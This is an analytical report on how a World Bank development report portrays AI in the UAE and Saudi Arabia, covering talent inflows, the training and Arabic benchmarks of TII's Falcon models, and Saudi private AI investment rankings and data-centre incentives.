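Both newspapers link the inflow to residency rules. According to Al Bayan, the World Bank's report says that the UAE reinforced the trend by offering long-term residency to AI experts in fields such as machine learning and model development. Ata presented the residency offers as a cause, writing that the Bank "attributed part of this success" to the incentives. The World Bank team gives no reason for either Gulf state's gain in the passage with the talent figures or in its endnote.

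The explanation is plausible because a foreigner's right to live in the UAE usually depends on having a job there, so losing the job can mean leaving the country. A long permit reduces that risk, which should matter most to people with families and good offers elsewhere. But neither newspaper gives evidence of an effect, such as a rise in arrivals after the rules changed or a comparison between people who qualify and similar people who don't. The net flows can't show an effect either, because they don't record what kind of permit anyone has.

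Demand for workers is at least as likely a cause, because it was strong in both countries. Khaleej Times' *UAE led the global hiring surge in 2025* (2026) reports data from RemotePass, a company in the hiring business, showing that hiring grew by 39 percent in the UAE and 26 percent in Saudi Arabia, while median salaries rose by 18 and 17 percent. These figures cover all kinds of jobs and come from one company, so they are a rough guide at best. Demand for AI skills in particular also appears strong in the UAE. According to Stanford HAI, 2.9 percent of job advertisements there listed AI skills in 2025, compared with 2.6 percent in the United States and 1.9 percent in the United Kingdom.

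The sector is also attracting investment. In *UAE among top nations for AI adoption and talent amid investment boost*, Khan mentions investments and partnerships involving Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Data centres need few researchers once they are running, but projects on this scale bring engineering jobs and make workers more confident of finding their next job in the same city.

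It is harder to tell whether the arrivals stay, because a net flow of 31 could mean that 40 people came and 9 left, or that 400 came and 369 left. In the second case, the country would have a serious problem keeping people. Zeki also carries forward researchers' last known residence, so those who leave the UAE without updating their profiles still count as living there.

*Global talent mobility is slowing and shifting*, by the consultancy BCG, reports that the UAE's share of AI talent moving between countries rose by 3.0 percentage points in 2025, based on LinkedIn profiles. BCG also plots each country's inflow against its ratio of inflow to outflow, as an indicator of retention. That ratio is more informative than a net figure, but it can be misleading where arrivals have recently surged. People who came in 2025 have had little time to leave, so the ratio would be high at first even if most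 of them went home after three years.

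## The Falcon models and what the report credits them with

The best-known product of the UAE's AI research is Falcon, a family of language models from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi. The World Bank team credits TII with releasing models that anyone can download and training them further on Arabic and its dialects. Both statements are accurate, but neither comes with a test score or comparison, so they don't show how good Falcon is.

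### Where Falcon appears and where it doesn't

On page 75, the WDR lists TII among eleven organisations whose models people can download and modify. The others include Google, Meta, DeepSeek and India's Sarvam AI. The WDR uses the list to argue that developers in poorer countries can build applications on these models cheaply, and that companies with closed models have to keep their prices down or offer something better.

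On page 88 the team is more specific, writing that TII "developed the Falcon family of models, then extended them" with data in Arabic and regional dialects. The team gives this as an example of what developers can do when a model handles a language so badly that no application built on it will work well. The endnote cites a TII publication from 2025, so the team probably meant the first Arabic version of Falcon, not the January 2026 versions.

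The team also explains why dialects are a problem. More than 400 million people speak Arabic, but everyday Egyptian, Gulf, Levantine and Maghrebi Arabic differ markedly from the formal written language that dominates training data. In an experiment the team cites, replacing one key word in a formal sentence with an Egyptian Arabic word cut a leading model's accuracy from 94 percent to about 65 percent. Another model's accuracy fell from 90 percent to about 55 percent.

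Falcon is missing from two boxes where a reader might expect it. Box 3.1, on the options for fitting a model to local needs, uses Latam-GPT, which a Chilean centre coordinated, and Sarvam AI's models as its examples. Box 7.3 covers languages with very little digital text or audio, mostly African ones. Arabic is much better represented, with 2.4 percent of the training data sets on Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models and data, the same share as Portuguese.

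Middle East AI News' *World Bank report refers to UAE’s AI progress* presents Falcon as one of the WDR's few examples of an emerging economy building models "from scratch rather than adapting existing ones". Neither passage in the WDR describes Falcon this way. The description fits the main Falcon models but not the Arabic version that the team seems to have had in mind.

### What TII trained from scratch

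A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training from scratch starts with random parameters and usually takes trillions of tokens. Continued pretraining trains a finished model on another large body of text to add knowledge, such as a new language. Fine-tuning uses much less data and changes how a model behaves, for instance so that it answers questions instead of continuing a text.

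TII has used all of these methods:

| Model | Parameters | Released | How TII trained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 7, 40 and 180 billion | 2023 | From scratch |
| Falcon 2 | 11 billion | 2024 | From scratch |
| Falcon3-7B | 7 billion | December 2024 | From scratch, without Arabic |
| Falcon-Arabic | 7 billion | 2025 | Continued pretraining of Falcon3-7B, then fine-tuning |
| Falcon-H1 | 0.5 to 34 billion | 2025 | From scratch, in 18 languages including Arabic |
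| Falcon-H1-Arabic | 3, 7 and 34 billion | January 2026 | Apparently continued pretraining of Falcon-H1, then fine-tuning |

The largest of the 2023 models was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly text from the web. Since then TII has concentrated on smaller models that are cheaper to run. *Falcon-H1* (2025), its technical report on these models, describes six sizes of model. The smallest has about half a billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, while the largest has 33.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 18 trillion tokens.

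Falcon-H1 also has an unusual design. Most language models are transformers, whose attention mechanism compares each token with the others in the text. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a document ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. State-space models such as Mamba instead keep a running summary of fixed size. Their computation grows only in proportion to the text's length, but they are less precise about details.

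Earlier Falcon models used either attention or Mamba. In every layer of Falcon-H1, the two process the same input side by side, and their outputs are then joined. To choose the proportions, TII's researchers divided the processing channels of a small test model into eight parts and tried all 21 ways of sharing them between attention, Mamba and the layer's other main component. The model performed best when attention got only one of the eight parts. The two largest Falcon-H1 models can take in 256,000 tokens at once, or roughly 200,000 words.

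TII's researchers report that the 34-billion-parameter version matches or beats open models of up to about 70 billion parameters, roughly twice its size, including Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. TII chose other open models for this comparison, not the strongest closed ones.

The Falcon licences are permissive but carry conditions. According to the *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024), TII based the Falcon 2 licence on Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and added an acceptable use policy. TII calls the Falcon-H1 licence open source, but the World Bank team reserves that term for models whose training data and code are available as well as their parameters. By that standard, Falcon-H1 is an open-weight model.

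### How TII added Arabic

Falcon had no Arabic version for its first two years, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model*. *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic* (Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2025) explains how TII made one. The original model had seen no Arabic in its pretraining and split Arabic words into 4.5 tokens on average, which made Arabic text slow and expensive to process. TII reduced the average to 2.2 by adding 32,768 Arabic tokens to the model's vocabulary.

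Random starting values for the new Arabic tokens would have disrupted what the model could already do, so each token began as a weighted average of existing tokens, with more weight on those closest to it in meaning.

The researchers then continued pretraining the model. When they started with 30 percent Arabic text, its prediction error jumped repeatedly, and the same happened with 10 percent. They solved this by training on about 30 billion tokens of English alone, until the model had adjusted to its larger vocabulary, and then raising the Arabic share in steps to 45 percent. This stage used 566 billion tokens, about 222 billion of them Arabic. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on 4.3 million examples of instructions and conversations, and on pairs of better and worse answers.

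Collections labelled as dialect make up at most 0.17 percent of the data at any stage, according to the paper. Over the whole of the continued pretraining, they total about 0.6 billion tokens, or 0.1 percent. The web pages in the data presumably contain more dialect, since people write informally online. Still, the WDR's mention of training on "regional dialects" could give readers an exaggerated idea of how much there was.

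Adding Arabic made the model worse at English. Its average score on 12 English tests fell from 43.9 to 38.3 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scored 42.2, compared with 53.1 for the fine-tuned Falcon3-7B. A country that adapts a model this way may have to keep a second one for English.

*Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (Alzaabi, 2026) reported that TII released its next generation of Arabic models in January 2026, along with another model, Falcon-H1R 7B. TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) describes training on around 300 billion tokens, split almost equally between Arabic, English and other multilingual text. The developers say they expanded the dialect sources "substantially" but don't say by how much. They very probably started from the finished Falcon-H1 models, though they don't say so outright, because 300 billion tokens is less than 2 percent of what the largest Falcon-H1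 model needed, and they write of preserving that model's abilities in other languages.

### Do models trained from scratch do better in Arabic?

Nayyar, the WDR's director, made a stronger claim in an interview than the report does. In *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* (The National, 4 August 2026), Fitzgerald quotes Nayyar as saying that models trained from scratch on local languages are "performing better than some of the other models on these local languages". The remark directly follows a description of Falcon. The WDR says only that training from scratch "can improve" performance on local languages and requires significant investment.

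Boussaha and colleagues compared Falcon-Arabic with other downloadable models of up to 13 billion parameters. These included ALLaM, from the Saudi data authority SDAIA, and Jais, another Emirati model. The overall score is the average of the seven tests on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard:

- ArabicMMLU has nearly 15,000 multiple-choice questions written in Arabic, on 40 subjects.
- ArbMMLU-HT is a human translation of an English test that covers 57 subjects.
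- EXAMS consists of questions at high-school level.
- MadinahQA has 983 questions on Arabic grammar and syntax.
- AlGhafa covers reading comprehension, sentiment and general questions.
- AraTrust has 522 questions on truthfulness and safety.
- ALRAGE has 2,100 questions about passages from 40 Arabic books, and another AI model grades the answers.

Separate tests cover Egyptian dialect, knowledge of Arab culture and school arithmetic. The table shows results for fine-tuned versions, on scales from 0 to 100.

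| Model | Leaderboard average | Egyptian dialect | Arab culture | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Arabic, 7B | 68.3 | 52.0 | 65.2 | 54.9 |
| Command R7B Arabic (Cohere, Canada) | 67.1 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 60.1 |
| ALLaM preview, 7B | 65.3 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B (Alibaba) | 59.8 | 45.0 | 53.3 | 62.6 |
| Jais-adapted, 13B | 58.1 | 49.1 | 71.5 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B (Meta) | 55.4 | 44.8 | 47.5 | 49.6 |
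| Falcon3, 7B | 42.3 | – | – | – |

The models with extra Arabic training score clearly higher than Qwen and Llama on Arab culture, and also higher on Egyptian dialect. Qwen scores highest in arithmetic, where the language matters less. Falcon-Arabic has the highest overall average, but ALLaM is slightly ahead of it on both dialect and culture.

Nayyar is right that models made for a local language can beat some general ones, but these results don't show that training from scratch is the reason. Falcon-Arabic, which had the best overall score, is an adapted model. It has the same design as Falcon3, and most of the two models' parameters share the same earlier training. The Arabic training raised its average score 26 points above Falcon3's.

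The Jais models in the table were also adapted from an existing model, Meta's Llama. Other versions of Jais were trained from scratch on Arabic, English and computer code, but the comparison did not include them. ALLaM is harder to classify because SDAIA has trained some versions from scratch and built others on Llama 2. If the tested version was trained from scratch, its higher scores than Qwen and Llama support Nayyar's remark, but it still scores below Falcon-Arabic.

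Boussaha and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Nayyar's. They write that multilingual and adapted models regularly rank near the top in Arabic, and that training from scratch would take trillions of Arabic tokens, which are hard to collect. They adapted Falcon3 for this reason.

Scores for larger models point the same way. *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026), a paper from April 2026, reports averages on the same seven tests:

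| Model | What it is | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic-DeepSeek-R1 | Chinese model adapted to Arabic | 80.2 |
| D2IL-Arabic-Qwen2.5-72B | Chinese model adapted to Arabic | 75.9 |
| Falcon-H1-Arabic, 34B | Emirati model with extra Arabic training | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | General American model | 74.5 |

The paper's own researchers made the best model here, an Arabic adaptation of DeepSeek-R1. It also beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on average and on four of the seven tests. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and newer general models would probably do better.

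Falcon does well for its size, since DeepSeek-R1 has about 20 times as many parameters. But it isn't the best Arabic model, and TII's statement that it outperforms Llama 3.3 is based on a lead of 0.4 points in the table. TII notes that its scores can differ from the official leaderboard's by up to about a point because it uses different software. A larger Falcon is also not necessarily better at dialects. On the test of Levantine and Egyptian Arabic and Arab culture, the 7-billion-parameter version scores in the mid-50s and the 34-billion-parameter version around 53.

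The leaderboard is not fully independent of Falcon. Three of the six people who wrote the Falcon-Arabic paper, including Boussaha, also helped create the current version of the leaderboard. Such overlap is common in a small field, and other teams' models currently hold the top places, so there is little sign of bias. A more serious limitation is that most of the tests are multiple choice, so they barely measure whether a model can write a good letter in Arabic or follow a caller who switches between dialect and formal speech.

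### Cost, and who could follow the UAE

The report praises Falcon in chapters that are mainly about how hard it is to build leading models. The first reason it gives is the initial cost. The hardware cost of a leading AI supercomputer has been growing 1.9-fold a year, and xAI's Colossus in the United States had cost more than $7 billion by June 2025. Making chips is also expensive, since a single machine for producing the most advanced ones costs at least $220 million.

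The team's other reasons apply after a company has paid for its model. A model with many users spreads its cost over more customers and yields more data, which helps improve the next model. Skilled people and investors also gather where the leading companies are, so latecomers fall further behind. State money can partly offset these disadvantages, but most developing countries don't have enough of it.

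Using a finished model is comparatively cheap and getting cheaper. The price of processing a million tokens with a model as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 two years later.

Figure 3.1 of the WDR shows how concentrated model building is, with one panel for all AI models and another for frontier models. A model counts as frontier if, when it came out, it was among the ten largest ever by the computation used in training. The United States accounts for at least half of the models in both panels. The UAE has no entry of its own, so it can only be part of "other countries", which together account for at most 7.1 percent in either panel.

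Falcon seems to have moved away from the frontier in this sense. A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computation:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For the largest Falcon of 2023, this comes to 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. For the largest Falcon-H1 of 2025, it comes to 6 × 33.6 billion × 18 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴. TII was therefore using no more computation for its largest model than two years earlier, while the leading companies were using far more. It probably got a better model from the same amount of computation, which is a sensible aim for a smaller developer. But Falcon has not kept up with the frontier, even with the UAE's capital.

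Adapting Falcon to Arabic was far cheaper. Boussaha and colleagues report 2.5 × 10²² operations for Falcon-Arabic, less than 1 percent of the figure for the largest Falcon-H1. Training took 3.4 days on 32 computers with Nvidia H100 chips. At the usual eight chips per computer, that is about 21,000 chip-hours, or about $63,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. A university or a small ministry could raise that sum, though it excludes salaries, data collection, failed experiments and the cost of Falcon3 itself.

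India's government gave Sarvam AI, the WDR's example of building from scratch, access to more than 4,000 H100 chips for six months. If Sarvam used them around the clock, that would be over 17 million chip-hours, more than 800 times as many as for Falcon-Arabic. Sarvam built two models with this support, one with 30 billion parameters and one with 105 billion.

A country without Gulf capital could therefore copy the Arabic step but not the base model. It wouldn't need its own base model, because it could start from someone else's, as the makers of Latam-GPT did with Llama 3. Nearly 200 professionals and more than 60 institutions from 15 countries worked on that project, so no single government had to supply all the expertise. For many purposes, even adapting a model is unnecessary. Buenos Aires improved its city chatbot by linking an existing model to a database of more than 1,300 government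 procedures.

For smaller languages, a shortage of text is likely to be a greater obstacle than a shortage of chips. TII had 222 billion tokens of Arabic, while most African languages have fewer than ten hours of clearly licensed, usable audio. For a poor country that wants AI in its own language, Malawi's approach to this problem is a more useful example than Abu Dhabi's. A partnership between a World Bank programme and a national research network in Malawi signed 15 agreements with media houses and government agencies. The amount of high-quality audio in Chichewa rose from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at an estimated cost of less than $10 an hour.

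### The case for a national model

Falcon's developers defend it partly on cultural grounds. Boussaha and colleagues cite the Arabic saying "your hand is in cold water", which describes someone who lives in comfort without worries. Qwen's answer described a state of confusion and unease, and Llama's described a person who needs help with money. Falcon-Arabic's answer was correct. Boussaha and colleagues attribute such errors to a lack of Arab material in general models and to heavy use of machine translation, which they avoided in the Arabic text for their continued pretraining. This is only one example, but the culture scores also suggest that general models have trouble with Arab culture.

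National pride is also part of the case for Falcon. Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Arabic Version Of Its Falcon LLM* quotes Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, as proud that the Arab world's best-performing model "was built in the UAE". TII's product page, *Falcon-H1-Arabic*, promotes the newer version as "purpose-built" for Arabic. The higher scores of the adapted Chinese models show that a purpose-built model is not necessarily the best.

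A better argument for Falcon is that it adds to the supply of open models, on which the WDR's advice to poorer countries depends. The share of notable new models that are open fell from 56 percent in 2020 to about 40 percent in 2025, and Meta released its recent Muse Spark as a closed model. If other companies do the same, countries that rely on free models could be left with outdated ones. A state-backed institute has reasons to keep releasing models even when they earn no money. Falcon-H1 covers Hindi and Urdu as well as Arabic, so it could be useful well beyond the Gulf. However, none of its other languages is native to sub-Saharan Africa, where the shortage of suitable models is worst.

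Falcon gives the UAE only limited independence. Nobody can withdraw a model that the country built and stores itself, but TII trained Falcon-Arabic on American-designed chips. The World Bank team warns that countries running open models at scale still need either such chips or a foreign cloud provider.

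## Saudi Arabia's place in private AI investment

Falcon depends on government backing, which statistics on private investment largely leave out. MCIT cites such a statistic in its statement on the WDR, which places Saudi Arabia among the world's top ten countries for private AI investment. The Saudi Press Agency makes the same claim in a report that UNA, a union of news agencies from Islamic countries, distributed under the headline *The World Bank ranks Saudi Arabia among the top ten countries globally*. Neither text gives a rank, a sum or a year.

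The claim is accurate for 2025, when Saudi Arabia ranked tenth with $2.03 billion in private AI investment. That was 0.7 percent of the American total and less than Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, reportedly spent on a single foreign investment a few months later.

### A clause about data centres

The WDR mentions Saudi Arabia in passing on page 250, in the chapter on how governments can help companies and workers use AI. It gives the country as an example of one that attracts private money for data centres, describes it as "among the top 10 countries in terms of global private AI investment" and notes its incentives.

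The endnote to this sentence cites an April 2026 blog post by Donovan Vanderbilt, who writes about Saudi Arabia on a private website. The note comes at the end of the sentence, so the team may have meant it to support only the part about incentives.

Vanderbilt's blog would be a weak source for the ranking. Vanderbilt writes in *Year of the Machine*, another article on the site, that a government data centre called Hexagon was inaugurated in early 2026 with a capacity of 480 megawatts. According to MCIT, the kingdom's data centres had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, only 27 more than in 2025. Most of Hexagon's 480 megawatts must therefore have been planned capacity.

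The team was more likely referring to the AI Index ranking in its endnote to the overview. Middle East AI News' *UAE, Saudi Arabia leadership highlighted in Stanford AI Index* had already reported both the Saudi rank and the sum.

### The ranking

The table combines three Stanford HAI charts, each showing 15 countries. If a country is missing from a chart, the table gives the highest value it could have had.

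| Rank in 2025 | Country | Private AI investment, 2025 ($ billion) | Total, 2013–25 ($ billion) | Newly funded AI companies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 285.88 | 757.27 | 1,953 |
| 2 | China | 12.41 | 131.83 | 161 |
| 3 | United Kingdom | 5.90 | 34.07 | 172 |
| 4 | France | 4.36 | 15.57 | 84 |
| 5 | Canada | 4.28 | 19.59 | 79 |
| 6 | India | 4.09 | 15.39 | 108 |
| 7 | Germany | 3.89 | 17.16 | 92 |
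| 8 | Israel | 3.58 | 18.54 | 64 |
| 9 | Australia | 2.52 | 6.50 | 38 |
| 10 | Saudi Arabia | 2.03 | at most 4.24 | at most 33 |
| 11 | Singapore | 1.82 | 9.09 | 49 |
| 12 | South Korea | 1.78 | 10.75 | 59 |
| 13 | Belgium | 1.20 | at most 4.24 | at most 33 |
| 14 | Japan | 1.11 | 7.00 | 56 |
| 15 | Sweden | 0.97 | 8.24 | at most 33 |
| – | United Arab Emirates | at most 0.97 | 4.24 | at most 33 |

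The United States received 83 percent of the world's $344.66 billion in private AI investment. US companies raised 141 times as much as Saudi companies, and Chinese companies raised six times as much as Saudi companies. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single funding round, nearly 20 times all private investment in Saudi AI companies that year.

Saudi Arabia's position looks stronger when the United States is excluded. Investors put $58.8 billion into AI companies in other countries, and 3.5 percent of that went to Saudi companies. Saudi Arabia ranked ahead of Singapore, South Korea and Japan, all of which have much longer records in technology.

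The UAE isn't in the 2025 ranking, so its companies raised at most $0.97 billion, less than half the Saudi sum. The UAE is well ahead of Saudi Arabia in ChatGPT use, however.

### What the figure includes

The numbers come from Quid, a company that keeps a database of AI-related investments. Stanford HAI uses the database to track four kinds of corporate investment: takeovers, purchases of minority stakes, public share offerings and private investment. The ranking covers only private investment, which accounted for 59 percent of the total in 2025. Private investment here means venture capital, private equity and other private financing for AI companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013.

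The ranking therefore excludes a company's spending on its own data centres. If Amazon builds an AI data centre near Riyadh, the cost doesn't count as private AI investment in Saudi Arabia. This makes the figure a poor fit for the sentence on page 250, which is about attracting investment in data centres.

The investment totals also seem to exclude deals of unknown size. Quid recorded 5,505 deals worldwide in 2025, including 324 of undisclosed value. Dividing the world total by the other 5,181 gives $66.5 million, the average that Stanford HAI reports. One large undisclosed deal in Singapore or South Korea could therefore change the order around tenth place, because only $250 million separates Saudi Arabia from South Korea in twelfth.

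Stanford HAI apparently counts a deal toward the country of the company that receives the money, not the investor's country, since it writes of money that a country has "attracted" and of newly funded "U.S. companies". A company's country is presumably where it has its headquarters, in which case a start-up with most of its staff in Riyadh but its head office in London would add to the British total.

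The figure also doesn't separate foreign investors from domestic ones. A Saudi family that buys shares in a Saudi start-up adds to the total just as an American venture fund does. A high rank therefore shows that a country's AI companies raised a lot of money, but it is weaker evidence that the country attracts foreign capital.

Government funding is the most important omission for the Gulf. Stanford HAI notes that Quid's figures don't account for government-backed funding in countries such as China, where state-initiated funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $131.8 billion of private investment China received from 2013 to 2025. In an article on the same data, Khan wrote that the UAE's total also excludes government funding for large AI projects and companies.

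It is harder to tell how the figure treats companies financed jointly by a state fund and private investors. A database of deals would normally record the full value of a funding round, so the $2.03 billion could include some state money. It could also include state money invested through private venture funds that raised part of their capital from the government. The line between private and state investment is less clear in Saudi Arabia than in most of the countries ranked above it, because the state is such a large investor.

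### How much one deal can change

Among countries ranked below China, investment totals are small enough for a single deal to move a country several places. Stanford HAI doesn't name the deals behind the Saudi total, so the table shows how hypothetical deals would affect it, with all other countries' totals unchanged.

| Change to the Saudi total | New total ($ billion) | New rank |
|---|---|---|
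| None | 2.03 | 10th |
| One deal of $300 million fewer | 1.73 | 12th |
| One deal of $1 billion fewer | 1.03 | 14th |
| One deal of $1 billion more | 3.03 | 9th |
| One deal of $3 billion more | 5.03 | 4th |

Deals of this size are rare but not extraordinary. Quid recorded 28 deals above $1 billion in 2025, up from 15 in 2024, and another 30 between $500 million and $1 billion.

The Saudi total appears to depend on a few large deals. At most 33 Saudi companies were newly funded, so the total comes to at least $62 million per newly funded company. The equivalent figure is $37 million in Singapore and $30 million in South Korea, but $66 million in Australia. This comparison is rough because the totals also include money raised by companies first funded in earlier years. But if two or three companies account for most of the $2.03 billion, Saudi Arabia could easily drop out of the top ten in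 a year when none of them needs new capital.

Vanderbilt gives a much larger figure of $9.1 billion, secured by Saudi AI companies through 70 deals in 2025. That would put the kingdom third in the table, ahead of the United Kingdom, but the figure doesn't belong in that ranking because Quid measured every other country. The average deal would be $130 million, almost twice the world average. Vanderbilt may be using a wider definition that includes state funding or companies for which AI is a sideline. The money may also not have been paid yet, since the summary at the top of the article calls it an "investment pipeline".

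### Humain and state spending

The Saudi state invests in AI mainly through its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF). The PIF owns Humain, which builds data centres and develops AI models and applications. According to Vanderbilt's website, the fund had about $925 billion in assets in 2025, more than 450 times the private AI investment that ranked the country tenth. A small shift in the fund's priorities could therefore affect Saudi AI more than a year of private investment.

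Some of this money goes abroad. In February 2026, Humain invested $3 billion in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to the website AI in Arabia. SpaceX then acquired xAI, leaving Humain with about 0.24 percent of the combined company, which was valued at $1.25 trillion. If Quid counts the deal, it will add to the American total for 2026. If Humain had invested the same amount in a Saudi company in 2025 and Quid had counted it, Saudi Arabia would have ranked fourth.

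The UAE's private investment figure is an equally poor guide to its spending on AI. MGX, a state-backed investor from Abu Dhabi, is a founding partner of Stargate, which plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on data centres in the United States by 2029. Even $100 billion is more than 20 times what private investors put into the UAE's AI companies from 2013 to 2025, although MGX is only one of several partners. Much of the Gulf's importance in AI comes from the money it supplies, which a ranking of recipients doesn't measure.

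Other sums in circulation measure different things, and several are announcements:

| What the money is for | Sum | Status | In the 2025 ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private financing of Saudi AI companies | $2.03 billion | Raised in 2025 | Yes |
| Saudi data centres and digital infrastructure | More than SAR 56.2 billion (about $15 billion) | Reported by MCIT in 2026, no period given | No, or only a small part |
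| Humain's stake in xAI | $3 billion | Invested in February 2026 | No |
| "AI Zone" by Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Humain | $5 billion | Announced in May 2025 | No |
| DataVolt's data centre at Neom | $5 billion | First phase due by 2028 | No |
| All reported Saudi AI infrastructure commitments | More than $100 billion | Mostly plans | No |

The figure for data centres and digital infrastructure is from MCIT, which links it to growth in capacity up to the first quarter of 2026. It is the best indication of what public and private investors together have put into physical infrastructure, but it also covers digital infrastructure that has little to do with AI. The figures for total commitments and for Neom, the state's development on the Red Sea coast, are from Vanderbilt.

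The AWS deal shows why these sums should be kept separate. Arab News describes the $5 billion as a joint investment by AWS and Humain, so part of it is state money. The amount is also more than twice Saudi Arabia's total in the ranking, so the ranking can't include all of it. Stanford HAI lists the deal among the events of 2025 because the companies announced it that year, which doesn't mean they spent the money then.

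Companies can also scale back their plans. The World Bank's 2026 report points out that a data centre can't be moved once it is built, which gives the host government more bargaining power. Companies that fear sudden rule changes may therefore commit money for shorter periods or not invest at all.

War has added another risk. In March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged large cloud facilities in the Gulf. The World Bank team writes that insurers, governments and investors then had to reconsider gaps in standard insurance, which excludes losses from armed conflict. The strikes came after the period the ranking covers, but they may discourage some private investors in 2026 and leave the state to pay for more of the planned construction.

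### One good year or a lasting position?

Saudi Arabia does much worse over a longer period. It isn't among the 15 countries with the most private AI investment from 2013 to 2025, so its total for those 13 years was at most $4.24 billion, the figure for the fifteenth-placed UAE. At least 48 percent of the Saudi total therefore came in 2025. Among the countries in both of Stanford HAI's rankings, Australia has the highest 2025 share, at 39 percent, and China's is 9 percent.

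UAE companies raised more private investment than Saudi companies before 2025, at least $3.27 billion compared with at most $2.21 billion, but Saudi Arabia did better in 2025. The UAE's absence from the 2025 ranking may be partly due to chance, for the same reason that Saudi Arabia's tenth place may be.

Saudi Arabia compares better when investment is measured against the size of the economy. Private AI investment in 2025 was about 0.17 percent of the country's roughly $1.2 trillion annual output. Based on rounded output figures, this is well above the shares in Germany (0.08 percent), India (0.10 percent) and China (0.06 percent), all of which received more money in total. It is far below the American share of more than 0.9 percent. Singapore, just behind Saudi Arabia in total investment, reached 0.30 percent with an economy about half the size. The UAE's share was at most 0.17 percent of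 its $572 billion output, so it may have been close to Saudi Arabia's or far below it.

These comparisons support the claim that Saudi Arabia was among the ten countries whose AI companies raised the most private money in 2025, and that the sum was substantial for an economy of its size. They don't support MCIT's broader description of the country as a "global hub for artificial intelligence investment", if that means that private investors have consistently put large sums into its AI companies. The case for calling it a hub depends more on data centres and state funding, which the ranking doesn't measure.

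The Fast Company Middle East headline *Saudi Arabia ranks among top 10 global markets for private AI investment* is accurate if "market" means a place where companies raise capital. It does not describe how much Saudi customers spend on AI. MCIT's phrase "attractive destination" refers to AI talent, not investment.

The 2026 figures should show whether the 2025 result was a one-off. Saudi companies will probably need to raise more than $2.03 billion for the country to stay in the top ten, because private AI investment has been growing quickly worldwide. Humain's purchases abroad won't help the country's ranking, however large they are.

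## Government measures in both countries that the report uses as examples

Both governments have tried to attract the investors and researchers counted in these rankings, and the WDR uses several of their policies as examples. It cites Saudi Arabia for its data-centre incentives and for a platform that links public agencies' data. It cites the UAE for how it organises responsibility for AI in its federal government and for its work on AI literacy. The main text gives each policy one sentence and no evidence of results.

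| Policy | Page | The WDR's wording | Type of source cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi data-centre incentives | 250 | "combines tax incentives with special economic zones" | Blog post, April 2026 |
| Saudi data platform | 286 | "integrates data from more than 60 public agencies" | State news agency release, September 2024 |
| AI officials and authority in the UAE | 279 | "AI executives within federal entities and a unified federal authority" | News article, 2026 |
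| AI literacy in the UAE | 243 | "embedded AI literacy into its national competency framework" | Paper from a UN agency, 2025 |

The report also cites the UAE's long-term residency for AI experts (page 256), again without results. The same chapters give figures for the effects of some measures in other countries, but not for any of the Gulf examples. In a British trial, AI coding assistants saved technical staff in the public sector an average of 56 minutes per working day. A Czech training programme raised AI adoption among participating firms by 26 percent.

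### Tax incentives for data centres

The sentence about Saudi incentives appears in a passage on attracting private money for local computing capacity. According to the report, India gave data centres the legal status of infrastructure, which opened up financing usually reserved for roads and utilities, and clearer regulation in Malaysia and Thailand attracted investment from large cloud companies. The report gives no outcome for the Saudi incentives and otherwise mentions only the country's rank in private AI investment.

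A special economic zone is an area where companies pay lower taxes or face lighter rules than elsewhere in the country. Saudi Arabia announced one for cloud computing in April 2023, together with three others. The WDR doesn't say what tax rate investors get or how much revenue the state gives up.

The Saudi ministry MCIT, not the Bank, gives the capacity of the country's data centres as 68 megawatts in 2021, 440 in 2025 and 467 in the first quarter of 2026. Capacity grew by an average of 93 megawatts a year up to 2025 and then by 27 in a single quarter, so building seems to have continued at roughly the same pace.

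Vanderbilt's figure for the Hexagon data centre does not help verify the ministry's total for Saudi Arabia, since most of that figure must be planned capacity. Even if the ministry's total is right, it is less than a tenth of the five gigawatts planned for one campus in Abu Dhabi.

The increase doesn't show that the incentives worked. The ministry's series starts two years before the cloud zone was announced and has no figure for 2023, so it can't separate growth before the zone from growth after it. Demand for computing also rose in many other countries during these years. Measuring the effect of the tax breaks would require estimating how many of the data centres would have been built in Saudi Arabia anyway.

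The report is much more critical of such incentives in chapter 6, warning that countries may undercut one another to attract AI companies, leaving the public with much of the risk and the companies with much of the return. Its examples are Uzbekistan, which offers tax exemptions and cheaper electricity, and India, which has announced a tax holiday for foreign cloud providers until 2047. Saudi Arabia can probably afford to lose tax revenue more easily than most developing countries, so it is a poor model for governments with rising debt.

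The WDR also says that a local data centre needs AI talent, start-ups and affordable energy around it, or it may become "stranded infrastructure". After describing the Saudi example, MCIT says that the national approach links investment to talent, start-ups and energy. The WDR presents these as conditions for any country and doesn't say that Saudi Arabia meets them. Energy is probably the easiest for the kingdom. Water may be a bigger problem, since the WDR lists pressure on household and farm supplies among the drawbacks of data centres, and most of Saudi Arabia is desert.

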